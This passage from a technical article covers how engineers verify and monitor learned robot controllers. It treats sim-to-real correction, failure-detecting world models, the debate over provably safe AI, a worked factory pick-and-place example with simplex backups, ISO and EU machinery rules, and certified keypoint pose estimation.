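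Engineers can estimate the correction for one site by running some attempts both in simulation and in reality. Suppose a simulated cart succeeds in 98% of 10,000 runs, and the engineers repeat 50 of these runs in the real aisle. If 49 of the 50 succeed in simulation and 46 in reality, they would lower the estimate by 6 points, to 92%. SureSim, a method covered in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, computes confidence intervals from simulated and real runs combined in this way. When the simulated outcomes predicted the real ones poorly, the combined estimate was no more precise than one from the real runs alone.

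### Detecting trouble during a run

Engineers can also look for signs of a false assumption while the robot is working. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built a monitor for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. Their world model, trained only on successful runs, uses recent images, joint positions and commands to predict what the robot will observe next and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty tends to rise when the robot does something unlike the training runs, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. They set this threshold by applying conformal prediction to seven further successful runs.

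Across 32 ways of dividing the data, the monitor flagged an average of 95.1% of failed runs and passed 87.9% of normal ones. The test set had only nine failures, mostly dropped cables, and seven normal runs. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the results don't show how well the monitor would work with an autonomous controller.

Conformal prediction limits the rate of false alarms here, but not the rate of missed failures, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their data violate its assumptions. *Foresight* (2026) describes a similar monitor, whose guarantee also holds only if the calibration data match the conditions of use. It adds that large world models may be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions. Besides detecting a missing beam, the racing car would need a safe way to respond before it reached the wall.

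### The dispute over physical guarantees

The corridor crashes are relevant to a dispute about proving the safety of far larger systems. In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed "provably safe AI", a strategy that relies on mathematical proofs to keep powerful AI systems from causing harm. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, want to extend such proofs to physical machines. They propose formalising the design rules of mechanical, electrical and chemical engineering and basing them on fundamental physics, and they expect AI to do much of this work.

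Sceptics object that a proof applies only to a mathematical model. Only measurement can show that the model matches the machine, its surroundings and the starting state of both. No measurement is complete, and something the model leaves out may cause an accident. Even if the model is perfect, the owner must check that the real machine still matches it, without worn parts, manufacturing defects or tampering, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the inspections. On this view, formal methods are valuable for finding software errors, but claims about physical safety will remain estimates.

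Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who supports verification research, raises the further objection in the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's article that safety also depends on the people and organisations around a machine. For example, he doubts that anyone could write an adequate world model or safety requirement for a biology lab without blocking legitimate research.

Omohundro replies in the same discussion that a proof needs only an enclosure, his word for an over-approximation of the real behaviour, rather than an exact simulation. He adds that a complicated AI system can produce a simple control program together with a proof that the program meets the safety requirements. People can then refuse to run any program without such a proof, and they don't have to verify the AI system directly. Omohundro accepts that assumptions can fail. For instance, an adversary might weaken a steel beam during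 manufacture. He answers that the model should include such vulnerabilities. Where certainty is impossible, a proof can still bound the probability of failure.

The racing car results support the sceptics on one point. The test environment was about as simple as a physical site can be, with bare walls of known dimensions and only four state variables, but the model still left out something important. Verified controllers crashed in 36 of 100 runs in the unmodified corridor.

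But missing beams are a specific failure that an enclosure could include. There are 20,349 ways to lose five beams out of 21, and a verifier could cover all of them at once by letting each beam's reading take any value from the true distance up to 5 m. However, all four controllers that the researchers tested with missing beams crashed in at least 17% of simulated runs, so no valid proof could show that they are safe. Omohundro's reply is therefore right about the proof, but the engineers would still need a controller that is safe when beams are missing.

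Another option is to change the building to fit the model. Covering the reflective surfaces reduced crashes from 48 to 11 without any change to the controllers or the proofs. Operators of a fixed site could do the same, but they would need the inspections that sceptics emphasise, since a cover might fall off.

Measurements from a toy car in a corridor are no evidence for or against either side's most ambitious claims, which concern whether anyone can model a living cell and whether AI will soon formalise whole branches of engineering. A more relevant test would be one of the projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the idea but bet $10,000 against $1,000 that it won't succeed. To succeed, the project must produce a verified design and three working copies by the end of 2026, and the lock must then withstand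 expert attempts to pick it until the end of 2027. The person who took the bet has since put the chance of meeting the timetable below 10%, because no relevant project had started.

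## A robot cell on a factory floor

Covering the reflective surfaces in the racing car's corridor changed the building to suit the model. Factory engineers routinely make this kind of change. A robot cell is a fenced area containing an industrial robot and the equipment it works with. In an invented example, an arm picks steel brackets from a flat tray, 50 cm by 50 cm, and loads them into a press. A camera above the tray records one image while the arm is out of view. A perception network estimates a bracket's position and angle, and a conventional program moves the gripper there.

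This learned picker is easier to verify than a steering network because each pick relies on a single estimate from one image. The system doesn't use new images while the arm moves, so the bounds can't widen over successive steps. The engineers only have to prove that every estimate is accurate enough for the gripper to close around the bracket. If the camera also guided the arm as it moved, they would have to verify a closed loop, as in the braking task.

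### What the operator fixes and what still varies

| | What the operator can fix | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Positions of the tray, press and fence | A forklift bumps the tray; fixtures wear |
| Camera | Position, lens and exposure time | The mount loosens; dust settles on the lens |
| Lamps | Number, position and brightness | Lamps age or fail; daylight comes through a roof window |
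| Parts | The bracket's shape, from its 3D model | Position and angle; scratches, oil and rust; a new design |
| Robot | Path and top speed | Gripper fingers wear down |
| People | A fence with a locked gate | A technician enters to clear a jam |

If a knock tilts a camera mounted 1 m above the tray by half a degree, every bracket appears almost 9 mm out of place. The images may still look normal, so the engineers might not notice until the gripper misses.

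The 3D model of the bracket supplies training images and gives the verifier an exact shape, but it describes a clean, new part. Oil on a real bracket adds highlights that move as the bracket turns. Worn gripper fingers don't affect the image, but they may reduce the error the gripper can tolerate, and then a proof for the old tolerance is no longer enough.

People are as hard to model here as on a public road, so factories usually keep them out instead.

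### What each additional object costs

For illustration, suppose the verifier needs 0.1 seconds per grid cell (one small box of the state space, not the robot cell). Yang and Rinard's road proof took about 2.25 seconds of processor time per grid cell, so a computer with two dozen processors could reach that speed for a network as small as theirs.

The engineers divide the tray into 50 by 50 squares of 1 cm and the full circle into 36 steps of 10 degrees. They also allow for 10 lighting levels:

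| What varies | Grid cells | Time at an assumed 0.1 s each |
|---|---|---|
| Position and angle of one bracket | 90,000 | 2.5 hours |
| The same, with 10 lighting levels | 900,000 | 25 hours |
| The same, with one more freely placed object | 81 billion | About 257 years |

The additional object could be another bracket or a glove that someone dropped on the tray. It has 90,000 possible poses, and the verifier has to combine each with every pose of the first bracket. Even a thousand computers would need about three months to check every pair. If both objects are identical brackets, swapping them gives the same image, but this only halves the work.

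The 25-hour proof is possible because it counts states instead of pixel patterns, but it would be too coarse for most grippers. Tiler's error calculation gives a bound of at least 1 cm for a grid cell 1 cm wide, even if the network is perfect. If the gripper tolerates an error of only 5 mm, the cells have to be much smaller. Steps of 1 mm and 1 degree give 500 × 500 × 360 × 10 = 900 million cells, which would take almost three years to check on one computer or 25 hours on a thousand. A verifier that tracks how the estimate changes with the true position could use larger cells.

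### Removing variables

It's often cheaper to change the tray than to buy more computers. Suppose the new tray has 20 shallow pockets, and a bracket in a pocket can shift within a 1 cm range along each axis and turn within a 10-degree range. With steps of 1 mm and 1 degree, and 10 lighting levels, one pocket has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 grid cells. Verifying them takes about 17 minutes, or 5.6 hours for all 20 pockets.

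This calculation works only if the network receives an image of one pocket at a time. In an image of the whole tray, each additional bracket would multiply the number of grid cells by 1,000. A program should therefore crop the image to a single pocket before passing it to the network. The verification times for the pockets then add up instead of multiplying. A tall bracket can still cast a shadow into the next pocket, so the pockets aren't fully independent. Wider spacing or diffuse lamps would help.

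A roof over the robot cell keeps out daylight, which may reduce the 10 lighting levels to two or three. The fence keeps out people and forklifts, whose positions would otherwise become state variables.

Engineers can also separate locating the bracket from deciding where the arm may go. The tray, press and fence don't move, so a conventional program can plan a path that avoids them. If this program rejects every target outside the tray, even a completely wrong estimate from the network can't send the arm into the fence, and showing this requires no proof about the network. The network's accuracy then determines whether the gripper picks up the bracket, misses it or hits it, and a pressure sensor in the gripper can detect a miss.

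### Monitors that stop the robot

A proof covers a stated range of conditions, such as lamps at 80% to 100% of their original brightness. Since lamps age and mounts loosen, the robot cell needs a monitor that checks whether the conditions are still in that range and stops the robot when they aren't.

Many of the checks can be simple. A grey patch beside the tray shows how bright the lamps are. Printed markers on the tray's frame should appear in the same pixels in every image. If each pixel covers 1 mm of the tray, tilting the camera by half a degree moves the markers by about nine pixels. A switch on the gate detects whether someone has opened it.

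These measurements correspond directly to the proof's assumptions, unlike the alarms of a learned monitor such as the one for the cable-plugging robot. But a grey patch can't show that a bracket is oily, so the engineers have to include oil in the proof, clean the brackets before they reach the tray, or accept that neither the proof nor the monitor covers oily brackets.

Too many false alarms also make a monitor less safe. If the robot picks a bracket every 10 seconds around the clock, and 0.1% of images cause a false alarm, the robot stops almost nine times a day. Staff may then widen the limits or switch the monitor off.

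### A simple backup controller

When the monitor raises an alarm, a backup controller has to take over from the learned picker. The simplest one brakes the arm and holds it still. Engineers can then prove safety from the monitor and the backup alone, even if the learned picker is too large to verify. This design is often called a simplex architecture.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent a collision. Suppose the arm moves towards the press at speed v, the monitor and brakes take T seconds to react, and the arm then slows at a constant rate a. Before it stops, it travels

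d = vT + v²/(2a)

At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the arm travels 10 cm before it starts to brake and another 10 cm before it stops. The monitor must raise the alarm while the arm is still at least 20 cm from the press. At 0.25 metres per second, a usual limit when a technician works with the robot inside the fence, the distance falls to about 3 cm. A speed limit also gives the monitor more time and reduces the force of any impact, but it doesn't reduce the number of grid cells.

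The formula also holds only if the arm never exceeds v, so a separate part of the robot's control system has to enforce that limit. Heavy parts and worn brakes reduce a, so the engineers have to use its lowest value.

The monitor must not fail for the same reason as the picker. If both use the same camera, dust on the lens may cause a wrong estimate and prevent the monitor from detecting it. The robot should also stop if the monitor itself fails. Engineers therefore let the robot run only while it receives a continuous "safe" signal, so a broken cable stops it just as an alarm would.

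Finally, the backup has to be safe in every state from which the monitor may activate it. This is easier in a factory than in most of the earlier cases, because a stationary arm is usually safe, whereas a landing aircraft can't stop in the air. But the gripper must keep holding a heavy part when the power fails, and the robot shouldn't restart automatically when the alarm clears.

### How certified scanners and cameras differ from learned vision

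Factories protect people with devices that solve a simpler problem than finding a bracket. A safety laser scanner is a lidar that signals the robot to stop if anything enters a zone the engineers have defined. It doesn't need to tell a person from a trolley. Some certified camera systems monitor zones in a similar way.

The manufacturer specifies the scanner's range, its response time and the smallest object it reliably detects. Engineers use these figures to decide how large the zone must be. They commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner and robot together take 0.5 seconds to stop the arm, a person can walk 80 cm in that time, so the zone must extend at least 80 cm from the danger, plus an allowance for outstretched arms.

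Safety devices also need a low rate of dangerous failures. A common requirement for robots is performance level d, which means less than one such failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from how often components fail, how well the device detects its own faults, and whether a duplicate channel can take over.

This method is designed for components that break at random, but a network can be wrong without anything breaking. The same image produces the same wrong estimate every time, so a second copy of the network would make the same error. Testing alone couldn't show such a low rate either, because for 95% confidence the engineers would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one robot.

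Certified scanners also depend on assumptions about the site, because a mirror-like surface can deflect their beams, as happened with the racing car's lidar. Some scanners can use a fixed wall as a reference and stop the robot if the measured distance to it changes. This would have been harder for the racing car, because its distance to the walls changed constantly.

### Standards for robot cells and for AI

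The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 (ISO, 2025) treats the robot by itself as an incomplete machine, which makes sense because the same arm can be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a knife. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers complete robot applications and cells, from integration and commissioning to maintenance and decommissioning.

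The previous edition dated from 2011. According to The Robot Report, the revision took nearly eight years and incorporated a separate specification for collaborative robots, which share their workspace with people. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* lists further changes, including cybersecurity requirements and a new classification of robots, with safety requirements and test methods for each class.

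ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) covers AI and functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and the use of AI to design safety functions. The bracket picker is controlled by AI, and the scanner, gate switch and brakes provide the conventional protection. If engineers replaced the scanner with a network that recognises people, the AI would be inside the safety function, and they would need much stronger evidence about it.

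TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information rather than requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is being written in several parts. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes the second part as guidance on methods and architectures, again including conventional functions that protect a system using AI. The third part is to give examples of application, and the comment period on its ISO/IEC committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

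### The law on learned safety components

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the European Union. It replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must apply it from 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023).

The regulation allows software to be a safety component. To qualify, the component must have a safety function, and its failure must endanger people. It must also be sold separately, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary replacement. The bracket picker doesn't qualify, because its function is to find brackets and the cell can't do its job without it. A separately sold network that detects people and stops the arm could qualify.

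Manufacturers can assess the compliance of most machines themselves, but the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require independent assessment. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and another is machines with such systems built in.

It is unclear whether a network with fixed parameters counts as "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning in operation, which most machine learning models don't do, according to the testing and certification company Intertek (2025). Intertek still favours a broader reading, in which a network trained before delivery can count if it was designed to adapt its behaviour based on that training. Under that reading, many more manufacturers would need an independent assessment,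 which companies like Intertek sell. The narrow reading fits the phrase better, but a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on it without asking an assessor.

Official guidance may settle the matter. The bodies that carry out these assessments have a joint recommendation on the two machine-learning categories, which the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) lists in its second revision. The European Commission is also preparing a guide to the whole regulation, but IBF Solutions says the published chapters are drafts that may change.

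The EU's AI Act could have required a second assessment of the same machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act so that most of its requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety organisation, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

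The amendment also clarifies which AI systems count as safety components under the AI Act. A system used only for automation, convenience or quality control does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The operator of the bracket picker could argue that the fence contains every failure, including a bracket that flies out of the gripper. Without a fence, the same network might be a safety component. It would be high-risk only if it also belonged to a product that needs an independent assessment, so the meaning of "self-evolving" matters here too.

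Neither law requires a mathematical proof. A proof could support a manufacturer's case that a learned component is accurate under stated conditions, but the manufacturer would still have to show that those conditions hold in the factory.

### Change control

The Machinery Regulation also defines a "substantial modification" to an existing machine as a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes further protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system.

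Retraining the bracket picker inside an unchanged fence would usually not meet this definition, but it would invalidate the proof. The operator therefore needs stricter rules for the proof than for the law:

| Change | What the engineers have to do |
|---|---|
| New network parameters | Run the verifier again |
| New bracket design | Create a new part model, retrain if necessary, and run the verifier again |
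| Replacement lamp | Measure the brightness and check that it lies in the verified range |
| Camera removed for cleaning | Check the markers, and recalibrate if they have moved |
| Different gripper | Check whether it tolerates the proved error |
| New processor or software library | Check whether rounding could change a narrow result |

Software can enforce some of these rules. For example, it can compute a digital fingerprint of the network file and keep the robot from starting if the fingerprint doesn't match the verified network's. This check can't detect that a new supplier's brackets are slightly shinier, so the purchasing department also needs to know which properties of the parts the proof assumes.

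### Pose estimation for a parked aircraft

None of the proofs described so far concerns a learned vision controller in a working factory. The closest work on pose estimation is by Changliu Liu's group at Carnegie Mellon University, which also studies assembly robots. Luo, Wei and colleagues worked with Boeing on a system that estimates the pose of a parked aircraft from an overhead image, described in *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024). A factory could use the same kind of system to estimate the pose of a bracket.

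The network locates 23 keypoints, which are known positions on the aircraft's body. For each keypoint, it computes a heatmap that scores every pixel, and the highest-scoring pixel is the estimated location. A geometric algorithm then finds the pose that best matches all 23 locations.

To verify this system, Luo and colleagues chose a permitted pose error, such as 10 degrees around each axis, and calculated how far each keypoint could move without exceeding it. They then grouped the heatmap's pixels into patches so that the permitted locations for a keypoint fell into one patch. The verifier only had to prove that this patch always gets the highest average score, which is the same task as proving that a classifier always gives the right label.

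They described the possible images as blends of an original image X₀ and several altered versions:

X = w₀X₀ + w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1, which suits changes in lamp brightness very well. If each pixel value is proportional to the light that reaches it, an image taken with half-dimmed lamps is an exact blend of a bright and a dark image. Blending doesn't work for movement, because a blend of two images with a bracket in different places contains two faint brackets rather than one bracket halfway between them. Luo and colleagues leave movements of the object and camera to future work, so their method can't yet verify a grid cell in which a bracket changes position.

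They tested 200 images with a small network that takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives the share they certified, out of the images on which the unaltered estimate was acceptable, and the average time per image:

| Change to the image | Certified, 10° permitted | Time | Certified, 15° permitted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 2 levels out of 255 | 56.0% | 223 s | 88.5% | 65 s |
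| Contrast, up to 1% | 56.0% | 176 s | 87.4% | 49 s |
| Objects beside the aircraft | 55.3% | 73 s | 85.5% | 23 s |
| Objects covering part of the aircraft | 28.0% | 109 s | 50.4% | 60 s |

The permitted position error was also 50% larger in the 15-degree tests. The rows with objects use blends with four altered images.

These tolerances are loose for a factory. An angular error of 10 degrees moves each end of a 10 cm bracket by almost 9 mm. The lighting changes, however, are small. Dimming a lamp by 1% reduces every pixel value by about 1%, so ten lighting levels that each cover a contrast change of 1% in either direction would span only about 20% in total.

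The certificates also do not completely prove that the pose is within tolerance, because the calculation from pose errors to keypoint errors uses a linear approximation. When Luo and colleagues moved the keypoints to the edge of their permitted ranges, about one sample in a thousand exceeded the 10-degree tolerance or the corresponding position limits. Shrinking the permitted ranges made this much rarer but cut the certified share for brightness changes from 56.0% to 14.8%. Their method also assumes that each heatmap has a single, symmetrical peak, which they support with measurements.

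Average times across the tests ranged from 12 seconds to 26 minutes per image, on a server with 48 processor cores and four graphics processors. A ResNet-18 with 12 million parameters took the longest. At these speeds, the 900,000 grid cells for the open tray would take between four months and 45 years, compared with 25 hours at the assumed 0.1 seconds each. An engineer who wants a proof should therefore start with a small network and a tray with pockets.

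### Checking keypoints together

The method has to give each keypoint its own error limit, although the pose depends only on the errors in combination. Suppose a bracket has two holes that are 100 pixels apart in the image, and the gripper tolerates an angular error of 3 degrees. If both estimates are 4 pixels too high, the bracket appears shifted but not rotated. If one is 4 pixels too high and the other 4 pixels too low, it appears rotated by 4.6 degrees. To exclude the second case, separate limits must keep each estimate's error below about 2.6 pixels. This also excludes the first case, which may be harmless.

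*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) removes this restriction by checking all the keypoints together. The verifier first computes a set that contains every heatmap the network can produce from the given images. A solver then searches this set for heatmaps whose highest scores give a forbidden combination of keypoint errors. If there are none, the network is certified. If the solver finds some, the result is inconclusive, because the set can also include heatmaps the network can't produce. Luo and Liu report that this method certifies many images under strict error limits where checking each keypoint separately fails.

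In their review of related work, Luo and Liu name runway landing and lane tracking as the main applications of closed-loop proofs with camera images. They do not mention factories, though companies may have verified factory systems without publishing the results.

### People inside the fence

A worker may walk into the robot's workspace, and a neural network may be used to predict what the worker will do next. Liu explains in the 2023 slides *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* that the standard robustness property can be wrong for such a network. That property requires the output to stay the same when the input changes slightly. But a small change in the path of a hand can mean that the worker is now reaching for a part instead of assembling one, so the prediction should change too.

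Liu's group therefore asked an expert to check altered examples before adding them to the training data. After the longest training run, the network predicted the worker's intention correctly in 92.0% of validation cases, compared with 81.6% after ordinary training. Automatically labelled examples reduced accuracy to 58.5%. The best network was still wrong in about one case in twelve, so it could help a robot plan its movements but couldn't replace a fence or a scanner.

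Liu also describes evaluating a robot in stages, first with a person in virtual reality, then with a dummy, and finally with a person beside the physical robot. This order limits the danger while engineers look for mistakes in their assumptions. Liu adds that verification algorithms still can't solve some of the problems engineers need to verify, and recommends studying real applications to learn which tools are missing.

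Many accidents with industrial robots happen during maintenance, testing or setup, when someone is inside the fence. In November 2023, a robot that moved boxes of peppers at a plant in South Korea killed a technician who was checking its sensor. The news agency Yonhap reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box. A proof that the robot locates every box correctly wouldn't have covered an image with a person in it. A gate switch can prevent the arm from moving at full speed while someone is inside, regardless of what the vision system detects.
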